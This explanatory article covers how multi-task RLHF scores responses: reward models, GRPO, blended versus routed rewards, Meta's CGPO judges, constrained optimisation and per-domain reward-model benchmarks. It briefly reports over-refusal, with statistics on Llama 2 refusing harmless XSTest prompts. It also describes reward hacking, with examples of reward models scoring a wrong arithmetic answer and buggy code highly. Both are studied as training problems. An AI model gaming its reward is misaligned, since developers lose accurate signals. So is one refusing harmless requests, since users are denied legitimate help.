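# Task-specific reward models and mixtures of judges in multi-task RLHF

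## How responses to different kinds of prompts are scored in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial, much longer training on text. The model writes responses to a large set of prompts, each response receives a score, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers use RLHF to turn a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

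Multi-task RLHF trains a model on many kinds of prompts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for example, describes a run that included coding, mathematics, writing, role-playing and question answering. The answer to a math problem is either right or wrong, but readers will disagree about which of two stories is better. If a prompt asks for instructions for making a weapon, the best response may be a refusal. Developers can score all of these responses with one reward, or they can treat each kind of prompt as a separate *task* with its own reward model and checks.

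### From human preferences to a score

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(a | x) to every possible response a and generates a response by sampling from that distribution.

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard early example of how a policy gets its scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three steps. First, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors. Second, contractors ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a *reward model* on the resulting pairs of preferred and rejected responses. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The reward model is a language model with a changed final layer that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Third, OpenAI trained the policy to write responses for which that number was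 high.

The bridge from pairs to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden quality r, and that only the gap in quality determines how often people prefer one response to another:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference between two responses' reward scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when they differ by 1, and about 95% when they differ by 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs.

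The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change any prediction. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, points out that a reward model may therefore rank the responses to one prompt well while its scores for two different prompts are not comparable. Disagreement among labelers in the data also limits how accurate a reward model can be. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose choices were not in the training data 69.6% of the time.

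### From a score to a changed policy

The training problem is then to maximise the average reward r(x, a) over prompts x and over responses a that the policy itself writes, subject to

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ KL_max

π_ref is the model at the start of this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. Xu and colleagues write a hard limit on the KL divergence, as above. OpenAI subtracted a multiple of the log ratio from the reward, which has a similar effect.

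Training limits how far the policy drifts from the starting model because the reward model learns mostly from responses that resemble the starting model's, and its scores become less trustworthy on responses that differ more. A policy strongly optimised against those scores will find responses that are scored wrongly. This is called *reward hacking*, where the measured reward goes up but the quality it was meant to measure does not. Xu and colleagues give an example from their own reward model, in which two responses simplify 9 · (12/7) · (−35/36). One loses the minus sign and ends at 15, but scores 4.75, while the other reaches the right answer, −15, and scores 4.59. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap is only a 54% preference for the wrong answer, but an optimiser will still push the policy towards it.

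The paper's second pair of responses are programs meant to recognise perfect cubes. The reward model gave 1.8 to a program with a long, hand-typed list of cubes full of errors, and 0.96 to a short program that the paper labels as high quality. The short program is also wrong, because it takes the integer *square* root, so it works for 8 but fails for 27. Running tests would have shown that both programs were wrong.

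Many recent projects optimise the policy with *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect from a prompt. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and uses their mean score as the estimate. Each response's *advantage* is its own score minus that mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable, and it clips the change to limit the size of each step.

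Suppose the policy writes eight answers to an arithmetic problem and six are right. Each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which comes to about +0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for each wrong one. If all eight answers are right, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

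This arithmetic lets tasks with different rewards share a batch, such as a 0-or-1 mark for a sum and a score with no fixed range for a poem. Comparison within a group removes any constant offset between prompts, and division by the standard deviation removes differences of scale. But if eight poems are about equally good, the division inflates small and perhaps meaningless differences in score to the same size as the difference between right and wrong. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a version that subtracts the mean without dividing, which avoids the inflation but lets a reward with a wide range count for more.

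DeepSeek also found that the best strength of the KL penalty differs between domains, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which both train on a language model's grades, also report runs without the penalty.

### Judges, verifiers and false refusals

A *judge* is a program or language model that checks whether a response meets a stated requirement. A *verifier* is a judge that follows fixed rules. It compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code on unit tests. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a reward of 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 if it is not. *K2-Think* (2025) describes a reasoning system trained on nearly 92,000 prompts that a verifier can check, in domains including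 mathematics, code, logic puzzles and tables.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The mathematics verifier used by Xu and colleagues looks for the answer in the last sentence, in a prescribed format, and fails correct solutions that end any other way. They accept this, reasoning that it also teaches the policy to follow formatting instructions.

When rules can't score a response, a language model can judge it. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* uses a frozen copy of the policy from before this training to check each response against a list of criteria. The reward is the share of criteria the response satisfies, minus a penalty for breaking the format. In this case the judge supplies the reward, but a judge can also filter responses, with a reward model ranking those that pass. The same judge can do either job, and a description of a training run that mentions "judges" could mean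 either.

One requirement that judges enforce is to avoid *false refusal*, the refusal of a harmless request. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about building a weapon in the video game Minecraft, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The largest Llama 2 chat model, with Meta's original system prompt, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and another 21.6% in part. GPT-4 refused 6.4% outright and 2% in part. These 2023 results are a poor guide to current models, but the paper's explanation, that the models had become too sensitive to particular words, is still useful. A reward that favours refusal whenever an alarming word appears would encourage this sensitivity.

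### Three prompts under four designs

Suppose training includes three prompts. The first is a request for instructions on making a bomb. The second is "How to kill the lights", which Xu and colleagues use in their test for false refusals. The third is a word problem about how much food Mike needs each week for three dogs that each eat half a pound a day. The correct answer is 3 × 0.5 × 7 = 10.5 pounds, but a policy still in training might output 12.

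The simplest design is a *pooled reward model*, a single model trained on the preference pairs from all tasks. The prompt is part of its input, so it can learn to score a refusal higher for the bomb prompt and a plain answer higher for the lights prompt, if the pairs reflect those preferences. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness when it collected rankings for InstructGPT, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation, so a reward model trained on those rankings might well score the bomb instructions above a refusal. For the dogs prompt, the pooled model has to detect one wrong number in a tidy explanation, but nothing in its training singles out arithmetic for checking.

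A *blended reward* is a weighted sum of the scores from several reward models, with the same weights on every prompt. Xu and colleagues warn that a blend of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may suit safe prompts but still produce risky responses to dangerous ones. The figures below, invented for illustration, show how that happens. The safety model gives a slightly lower score because of the word "kill", and the helpfulness model scores the wrong sum slightly higher than the correct one because the explanation reads well.

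| Prompt and response | Helpfulness | Safety | Blend 90/10 | Blend 10/90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb: instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Bomb: refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Lights: answer | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Lights: refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Dogs: 10.5 pounds | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Dogs: 12 pounds | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

With the helpfulness and safety rewards weighted 90/10, the policy learns to answer questions about bombs, while at 10/90 it learns to refuse questions about light switches. A 40/60 blend would handle both prompts correctly with these example scores, but someone has to find weights that suit every prompt at once. No choice of weights helps with the question about dogs, because neither reward model can identify the correct answer.

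Pooled reward models and blended rewards are easy to confuse because studies use either one as "the single reward" against which they compare something more elaborate. A pooled model has no weights to set by hand and can change its standards from prompt to prompt if it learned to do so from its training data, whereas a blend combines separate component models using fixed weights. Evidence that one of them fails is therefore not evidence against the other. For example, Xu and colleagues argue mostly against blended rewards, but the baseline they train with proximal policy optimization, an older alternative to GRPO, uses a pooled reward model.

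With a *routed reward*, the source of the score depends on the task: R(x, a) = r_k(x, a), where k is the task to which prompt x belongs. The safety model scores the bomb prompt, and the refusal wins by 1.0 to 0.0. The helpfulness model scores the prompt about the lights, and the answer wins by the same margin, provided that the prompt is labeled correctly. If the word "kill" has caused it to be labeled a safety prompt, the refusal wins instead, by 1.0 to 0.6. The prompt about the dogs goes to the scorer for mathematics. If that scorer is a reward model that favors tidy prose, the answer of 12 pounds still wins, but if it is a verifier, 10.5 earns 1 and 12 earns 0. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses this kind of routing, with rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks and, for general tasks, a language model that grades by a rubric written for each prompt.

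The remaining design is a *routed reward with judges as constraints*. Each task has a reward model and also a set of judges, and the reward counts only if the response passes all of them:

R(x, a) = r_k(x, a) if a passes every judge of task k, and 0 otherwise

Meta's constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO), from Xu and colleagues, works this way. They call its sets of judges a *mixture of judges*. For the bomb prompt, a safety judge can catch a response that opens with a polite warning, then gives the recipe, and still gets a high score from the safety reward model. For the lights prompt, a false-refusal judge gives any refusal a score of zero. For the dogs prompt, the verifier rejects the answer "12 pounds" however well it is written. The reward model then picks the clearest of the correct answers, which would be tied if only the verifier scored them.

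A score of 0 punishes a response only if acceptable responses score higher, and raw reward-model scores can be negative. In one safety example from Xu and colleagues, the better of two responses scored −0.44, so a response that broke the rules and got 0 would have outscored it. They prevent this by converting each score to a number between 0 and 1 before applying the judges' verdicts.

### Where the task labels come from

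The two routed designs require each prompt to be matched to a task. Xu and colleagues write that developers can sort the prompts as they collect them, or give a language model the task definitions and have it sort them.

In the first case, the label is often just the dataset of origin. In Meta's run, prompts from the school-mathematics collection GSM8K counted as mathematics, and prompts from XSTest counted as general chat, where a false-refusal judge applied. A harmless prompt like "How to kill the lights" was therefore checked for false refusals because it came from XSTest. Such labels take no extra work, and for a collection of math problems they are rarely wrong. Logs of real conversations are harder to label this way because they mix everyday questions, math problems and occasionally dangerous requests. Meta used one collection of chatbot conversations for general chat and another for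 "engagement", a task with a reward model that predicts whether users will like a response. The developers chose between these two rewards based on what they wanted more of, since nothing in such prompts determines which one should apply.

Sorting prompts with a language model works better on mixed logs but adds a new source of error. The sorting model must classify "kill the lights" as harmless, which requires the same distinction that the policy is supposed to learn. A prompt can also fit two categories, such as an arithmetic problem whose answer must be in capital letters, but CGPO's categories do not overlap, so it assigns the prompt to only one task.

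This task-specific scoring happens only in training. Users of the finished assistant don't label their questions by task, and a single policy has to answer them all.

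## The formal case for and against a separate reward for each task

With a blended reward and fixed weights w_1 to w_m, the policy learns to maximise

E[w_1 r_1(x, a) + … + w_m r_m(x, a)]

averaged over all prompts x and over the policy's own responses a. With a routed reward and L tasks, it learns to maximise

ρ_1 E_1[r_1(x, a)] + … + ρ_L E_L[r_L(x, a)]

Here E_k averages over the prompts of task k only, and the *task weight* ρ_k multiplies that task's gradient before training adds the gradients. For any one prompt, routing is a blend that gives one reward a weight of 1 and the others 0. The two designs therefore differ in whether the weights can change from prompt to prompt, and routing helps only if different prompts need different weights.

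### Two prompts that no single weight can handle

Take helpfulness and safety as the two rewards, with weights 1 − w and w. The scores in this table are invented.

| Prompt | Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Blended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Comply | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 − 0.9w |
| Harmful | Refuse | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.9w |
| Harmless but alarming | Comply | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.2w |
| Harmless but alarming | Refuse | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.7w |

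On the harmful prompt, refusal scores higher only if 0.1 + 0.9w > 0.9 − 0.9w, which means w > 4/9. On the harmless prompt, compliance scores higher only if 0.6 − 0.2w > 0.3 + 0.7w, which means w < 1/3. No value of w satisfies both conditions, and w = 0.4 satisfies neither. Routing ranks both pairs correctly, because the safety model scores refusal of the harmful request above compliance, 1.0 to 0.0, and the helpfulness model scores an answer to the harmless request above refusal, 0.6 to 0.3.

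More generally, a refusal gets the higher reward when w exceeds h / (h + s), where h is the helpfulness lost by refusing and s is the safety gained. A single weight works if this threshold is lower for every harmful prompt than for every harmless one. In the earlier example, the thresholds were 0.50 for the bomb and 0.71 for the lights, so a safety weight of 0.6 worked. Here they are 0.44 for the harmful prompt and 0.33 for the harmless one, so no single weight works.

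The order flips because the safety model scores a harmless answer at only 0.4. If it correctly gave 1.0, refusing would not raise the safety score, and any w between 4/9 and 1 would work for both prompts. The blend therefore fails because of a scoring error, which routing avoids by not using the safety model on that prompt. Reward models do make such errors, so routing has a real advantage, but that advantage shrinks as the models improve. It also depends on correct task labels.

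Xu and colleagues go further and claim that a blend of helpfulness and harmlessness inevitably reduces the gains on both. A blend can reduce these gains even when it ranks every response correctly. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of one response over another by exp(gap / β), where the gap is the difference in reward. For the bomb prompt in the earlier example, the gap in favor of refusal is 0.2 under the 40/60 blend and 1.0 under routing. With β = 0.2, the blend multiplies the odds of refusal by about 2.7, while routing multiplies them by about 148. But a developer can lower β to make up the difference, so the reduction isn't inevitable.

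### What a pooled reward model could learn

None of this counts against a pooled reward model, which can apply different standards to different prompts. Its score is a function of the prompt and the response, and so is a routed reward if the prompt's text determines its task. When a pooled model is trained on the preference pairs of all tasks, its loss is lowest when its score gaps on each prompt match people's preferences for that prompt. With unlimited data and capacity, it would rank responses exactly as the separate models do. Any advantage of separate models must therefore come from limited data, limited capacity or conflicting labels.

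Limited data is a reason both for and against separate reward models. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 training pairs that mention bombs come from harmful prompts. A pooled model can get nearly all of them right by preferring refusal whenever the word appears, and ten counterexamples may not be enough to correct this. A task label separates the harmless prompts from the harmful ones. But dividing the data by task leaves each specialist with fewer training pairs. *Scaling laws* for reward hacking point towards pooling, since earlier experiments recounted in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that larger reward models and more training data both reduce the problem.

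Capacity matters because a model of fixed size minimises its average loss over all pairs. If 90% of the pairs are chat, it can be poor at code and still have a low average loss. Separate models stop tasks from competing for capacity, but a developer with enough memory for four of them could instead run one pooled model four times the size.

Conflicting labels are a different obstacle. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, since the more helpful of two answers to "How to become a serial killer" is also the more harmful. A pooled model trained on both rankings of the same pair does best by predicting 50%, and so giving the two answers equal scores. Extra capacity can't help, because the input doesn't show which question the annotator was answering. Developers can fix this without separate models by keeping only the safety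 ranking for harmful prompts or by adding a task tag to the input. A tag would also distinguish Meta's "general chat" prompts from its "engagement" prompts, which look much alike.

A verifier's rewards are the hardest for a pooled model to reproduce, because the model is given neither the reference answer nor the result of running the code. It would have to calculate that three dogs need 10.5 pounds of food, or predict what a program will do. A sufficiently capable model could do this in principle, but running a unit test takes much less compute.

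### Conflict in the shared parameters

Xu and colleagues write that optimising each task independently avoids compromises between conflicting goals. This would be true of a policy that could set its responses to each prompt separately. Learning to refuse bomb requests would not affect its arithmetic, and the best policy would be the same for any positive task weights.

A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update for one task changes its responses on the others. CGPO adds up the tasks' gradients using task weights that its developers choose in advance. Suppose, to make up a tiny example, that the model has two parameters, with a gradient of (1, 0) for safety and (−0.8, 0.6) for helpfulness. For a small step, the change in a task's reward is proportional to the dot product of the step with that task's gradient. The results are:

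| Safety weight | Helpfulness weight | Step | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | (0.2, 0.6) | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | (1.2, 0.6) | +1.2 | −0.6 |

With equal weights, performance on both tasks improves slowly, while doubling the safety weight makes helpfulness worse. Developers who use routing therefore still have to choose weights. In a run without explicit task weights, the number of prompts from each task has much the same effect.

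Still, a bad task weight ρ does less damage than a bad reward weight w. When w is wrong, the blended reward scores the wrong response higher, and a better-trained policy will only produce that response more reliably. Each task's reward still favors the right response under a wrong ρ, and a larger policy may be able to satisfy both. Xu and colleagues accept that a large enough model could reach the optimum on both tasks. How often real tasks conflict at the model sizes developers use has to be measured.

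### What weighted sums can miss

Routing chooses one reward per prompt, so it doesn't settle how to handle a prompt that calls for two qualities. For example, an answer to a question about drug doses should be both helpful and cautious. Much of the theory about multiple rewards concerns such prompts.

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of scores that such policies achieve. Suppose only three policies are available, with (helpfulness, safety) scores of A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4). All three are Pareto-optimal. But if a weighted sum gives safety a weight of w and helpfulness 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1, then A scores 1 − w, B scores w and C scores 0.4. Either A or B always scores at least 0.5, so no choice of w selects C.

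*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains this geometrically. Each choice of weights corresponds to a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more than two objectives, that moves outwards until it last touches the set of achievable scores. The last point of contact is never inside a dent in the set's boundary, so the paper proposes changing the weights during training to reach these regions.

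Another remedy is the *weighted Tchebycheff* score, which measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal on each objective and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. With equal weights and an ideal of (1, 1), C's largest shortfall is 0.6 and the others' is 1, so C wins. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared this score with linear sums in small simulated environments, using 11 weight settings. Linear sums had trouble finding solutions in the dents, while the Tchebycheff score found several but still missed much of the front. Non-linear scores cause other problems in language-model training. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one variant of proximal policy optimization whose estimates became too noisy for the algorithm's usual clipping to control.

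It isn't clear how much of this carries over to language models. A policy that behaves like A half the time and like B the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both objectives. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities of responses, so if a policy can be any probability distribution, the set of achievable averages is convex, meaning it has no dents. Dents can appear only if the network can't represent some of these mixtures. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment* points to the non-linear relation between a network's parameters and its objectives, but a non-linear map can still produce a convex set, so this doesn't establish that the front has dents.

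A dent in the front is also unimportant if the objectives barely conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which optimises the software around AI agents, uses the Tchebycheff score but reports narrow fronts on its benchmarks. On one benchmark, a single design was best on both objectives by the end of the search.

A better reason to worry about averages is that the mixture of A and B gives a helpful but unsafe answer half the time, and a developer may well prefer to get C's moderate answer every time. To express that preference, the developer has to set a requirement for each response.

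### Constraints with adjustable weights

A constrained problem singles out one objective to maximise and sets a minimum for each of the others:

maximise J_0(π) subject to J_i(π) ≥ θ_i for every i

J_i(π) is the policy's average score on objective i and θ_i is the threshold. The standard method turns this into a weighted sum with *Lagrange multipliers* μ_i:

J_0(π) + Σ μ_i (J_i(π) − θ_i), with every μ_i ≥ 0

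Training alternates between improving the policy on this sum and adjusting the multipliers by μ_i ← max(0, μ_i − η(J_i(π) − θ_i)), where η is the step size. The developer chooses the thresholds θ_i, and the algorithm finds the weights μ_i. If the safety threshold is 0.8 and the policy averages 0.6, a step size of 0.5 raises the safety multiplier by 0.1. Once the policy averages 0.9, the multiplier falls by 0.05 per step.

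Using the final multipliers as fixed weights does not always solve a constrained problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple counterexample. An agent moves between a base and two regions, and must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much as possible of the rest at the base. It can achieve this by choosing at random between the two available moves at every step. With fixed weights, each step at the base earns a reward of 1 and each step in a region earns λ. If λ is below 1, the agent returns to the base too quickly, and if λ is above 1, it never leaves a region. If λ is exactly 1, all behavior earns the same reward, including staying in one region forever. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the mistaken idea that fixed multipliers are enough "the scalarization fallacy". A constrained problem may require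 a random policy, whereas an ordinary problem with one reward always has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

RLHF usually escapes this difficulty because of its KL penalty. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, a paper published at ICML 2026, maximise the rate at which people prefer the policy's responses on a primary objective, minus a KL penalty of strength τ, while keeping the rates on the secondary objectives above set thresholds. For given multipliers λ_k, their solution is

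π(a | x) ∝ π_ref(a | x) · exp((p(x, a) + Σ λ_k q_k(x, a)) / τ)

Here p is the chance that people prefer response a on the primary objective, and q_k is the same for secondary objective k. The expression in the exponent is a weighted sum. Since this problem has a unique solution, fixed weights equal to the final multipliers would give the same policy. The constraint adds no new policies here, but it lets developers set a minimum preference rate, which is easier to interpret than weights like "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe", whose meaning Agnihotri and colleagues question.

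The paper's argument against weighted sums is less convincing than its method. In its toy problem, prompts x and responses y are numbers between 0 and 1. For the rewards e^x + √y − y and −sin x − y², varying the weight would trace the whole Pareto front, from y = 0 to y = 0.25. The weighted baseline misses most of the front because it uses a single weight. For the other pair of rewards, (x + y)² and log((1 + x) / (1 + y)), the front curves inward, and every weighted sum chooses y = 0 or y = 1. But when x = 0, a policy that chooses y = 1 about 58% of the time and y = 0 otherwise gets the same average second reward as always choosing y = 0.5, and it raises the average first reward from 0.25 to 0.58.

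Agnihotri and colleagues also trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters. One experiment used Zephyr-7b-beta and three objectives, with reward models scoring the responses to 2,000 prompts:

| Training method | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| Weighted sum (MODPO) | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
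| One reward model for all preferences (PARM) | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Constraints with Lagrange multipliers (MOPO) | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The MOPO method beat the weighted sum on all three objectives, but PARM scored better than MOPO on harmlessness. Because the right thresholds are unknown in advance, MOPO periodically resets each one to a fraction of what a recent version of the policy achieved, so a developer with a firm safety requirement would need to set that threshold separately. Since all three objectives apply to every prompt, the experiment provides little evidence about routing.

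### Rewards that are useful only up to a point

With a fixed weight, each additional point of a reward counts the same, however high the policy already scores on it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives a formal account of how this goes wrong. Giving up some of one quality to gain more of another can be worthwhile at first but harmful later, as further gains bring less benefit or require giving up more of the first quality.

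Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, measured the effect on GPT-2, which they trained to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as informing or asking a question. In place of human ratings, they used the average of several other automatic measures of the text's quality and diversity. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which it peaked the *proxy point*. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best combination of reward values differed from the two separate proxy points.

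They then used these points as thresholds. Their most successful method, ξ-PPO, keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each reward at its proxy point. Its multipliers can become negative, which pushes a reward back down if it overshoots. A variant, μ-PPO, only requires each reward to reach its threshold, so rewards can overshoot. Both methods scored higher in evaluation than training with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues chose those weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. ξ-PPO was also more stable when they trained three times as long.

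Not every form of constraint helped. Maximising the weighted sum while keeping each reward *below* its threshold did worse than ξ-PPO and μ-PPO, apparently because training became unstable. Setting the thresholds 10% too high or too low also reduced the final score. Finding accurate thresholds requires some access to the true measure of quality, which in practice means paying people to rate responses. Moskovitz and colleagues could search for thresholds within a single, longer run, but they caution that they had only two rewards and a small range of plausible thresholds. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a reward model based on a language model, though again with a larger "gold" model in place of people.

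Both of Moskovitz's rewards applied to every prompt, so the result is evidence against fixed weights within a task rather than for routing between tasks. A routed reward can still be pushed past its proxy point, but routing makes it possible to stop at a different point for each task. Xu and colleagues cite Moskovitz's work to argue that one stopping point for all tasks is impractical, so CGPO allows each task its own KL limit.

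### Constraints without multipliers

Methods that adjust multipliers alongside the policy are called *primal–dual*. CGPO is a *primal* method, which changes only the policy. It has no penalty weight to adjust because a response that fails a judge gets zero reward. If at least one acceptable response has a positive reward, a policy free to choose any response maximizes its reward by giving the highest-scoring acceptable one. Xu and colleagues prove a similar convergence result for one version of CGPO, and they prefer the primal approach because multipliers need extensive tuning.

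The two approaches also suit different requirements. Multipliers usually constrain an average. If the average safety score must be at least 0.9, one response in ten can score 0 as long as the rest score 1. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be safe, but constrained the average because the stricter constraint was hard to train. CGPO constrains every response, which makes more sense for bomb instructions or wrong sums. However, it can't express a target such as refusing at most 2% of borderline requests, because no single refusal breaks that rule. It is also less tolerant of judge errors, since a good response that a judge wrongly rejects gets no credit from the reward model.

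## Whether specialised reward models judge better than a general one

If scarce data, limited capacity or conflicting labels hold back a pooled reward model, separate models should make fewer mistakes. Researchers can check this without training a policy by counting how often each reward model gives the higher score to the response known to be better in a pair. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) formally defines this *accuracy* and counts a tie as half a success, so guessing scores 50%.

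### Llama 2's two reward models

In 2023, Meta trained Llama 2, a family of openly released models, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It reasoned that a single reward model would have to tell hostile prompts from innocent ones as well as pick the better answer. Annotators wrote prompts, compared two responses to each and recorded how strongly they preferred one. They judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on safety, under separate guidelines, and produced about 1.4 million comparisons.

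Each specialised model also trained on some of the other's kind of data. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus a sample of its safety comparisons and of public datasets. The safety model trained on 90% safety comparisons and 10% helpfulness comparisons, and Meta found the helpfulness comparisons especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe.

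| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Safety, all | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta Safety, one response "significantly better" | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Meta Helpfulness, all | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Meta Helpfulness, one response "significantly better" | 64.6% | 80.7% |

The helpfulness and safety reward models each judged their own domain better than the other model did, by 7.0 points for helpfulness but only 1.7 for safety. The safety model had a larger advantage on the clear safety pairs, where it erred on 5.7% and the helpfulness model erred on 10.1%. The responses in many of the other safety pairs may have differed little in safety, since 82% of Meta's safety data consisted of pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe.

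Meta reported no results for a single reward model trained on all the data. Its figures therefore show that a model judges best on the kind of data it was mostly trained on, which is a weaker claim than that two specialised models judge better than one general model. The helpfulness model is the closest in the table to a general model, and it came within two points of the safety model on safety.

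During training, Meta combined the two scores with a piecewise rule:

R(x, a) = safety score, if prompt x has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15
R(x, a) = helpfulness score, otherwise

At the 0.15 threshold, 89% of the responses that the safety model flagged were unsafe (its precision), but it flagged only 55% of all unsafe responses (its recall). Whether an unsafe response was scored on safety therefore depended heavily on whether its prompt was tagged. If those rates hold for untagged prompts, nearly half of the unsafe responses to them would be scored only on helpfulness.

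The choice of reward model here depends on the response as well as the prompt, so the rule can catch a dangerous answer to an untagged prompt. But it also means that responses are ranked against each other using scores from two different models. A flagged response with a safety score of 0.14 outranks an unflagged one with a helpfulness score of 0.05, though nothing makes the two scores comparable. CGPO avoids this by giving a score of zero to any response that fails a judge.

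CGPO also does not use a separate reward model for each of its five tasks, which are general chat, instruction following, reasoning in mathematics and code, engagement, and responding to harmful prompts. Xu and colleagues used one helpfulness model for chat, instruction following and reasoning because they had seen that these tasks were positively correlated. They expected a model trained on the combined data to beat three separate ones, but did not present this as a result.

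### Scores by domain on current benchmarks

More recent benchmarks break accuracy down by domain. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In most domains, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. "Focus" tests whether a response stays on topic, and "ties" tests whether the model treats equally correct answers alike. The last row below shows the best score in each domain among the 21 leading models it lists.

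| Reward model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit (72B) | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Best listed model per domain | 87.2 | 66.3 | 89.8 | 96.9 | 98.4 | 90.6 | 88.2 |

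Switching between models by domain would thus raise the average by about four points over the best single model. This figure is optimistic because it comes from choosing each domain's best model on the same test used to score them. Half of the gain comes from mathematics, where a verifier could often replace the reward model. In the hardest domain, precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", Malik and colleagues labeled responses with small checking programs, and a developer could use similar programs as judges during training. Some of the domains where reward models are weakest therefore don't require a reward model to decide what is correct.

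Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *DualEval* (2026) compares how well a proprietary reward model and a public one predict which response people chose. The proprietary model did better in every domain, for example by 73.9% to 57.3% on coding and 87.5% to 70.8% on mathematics, so routing between the two by domain would always pick the proprietary one. On *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark of chat, writing, reasoning and safety prompts, one version of Skywork-Reward-V2 also led all four domains among the 11 models in the main results.

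*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, reported that most reward models are built for narrow domains and perform poorly outside them, and named generalist models as a promising direction. *RightDiff* (2026) presents one such model, which identifies the decisive differences between two responses before judging them. It averages 81.1 over two benchmarks, compared with 79.6 for the best proprietary judge. According to the paper, strong competitors often give up accuracy on chat or safety to gain it on mathematics, while its own model is consistent across these areas. If that holds up, the trade-off is specific to particular models, and a general model can avoid it.

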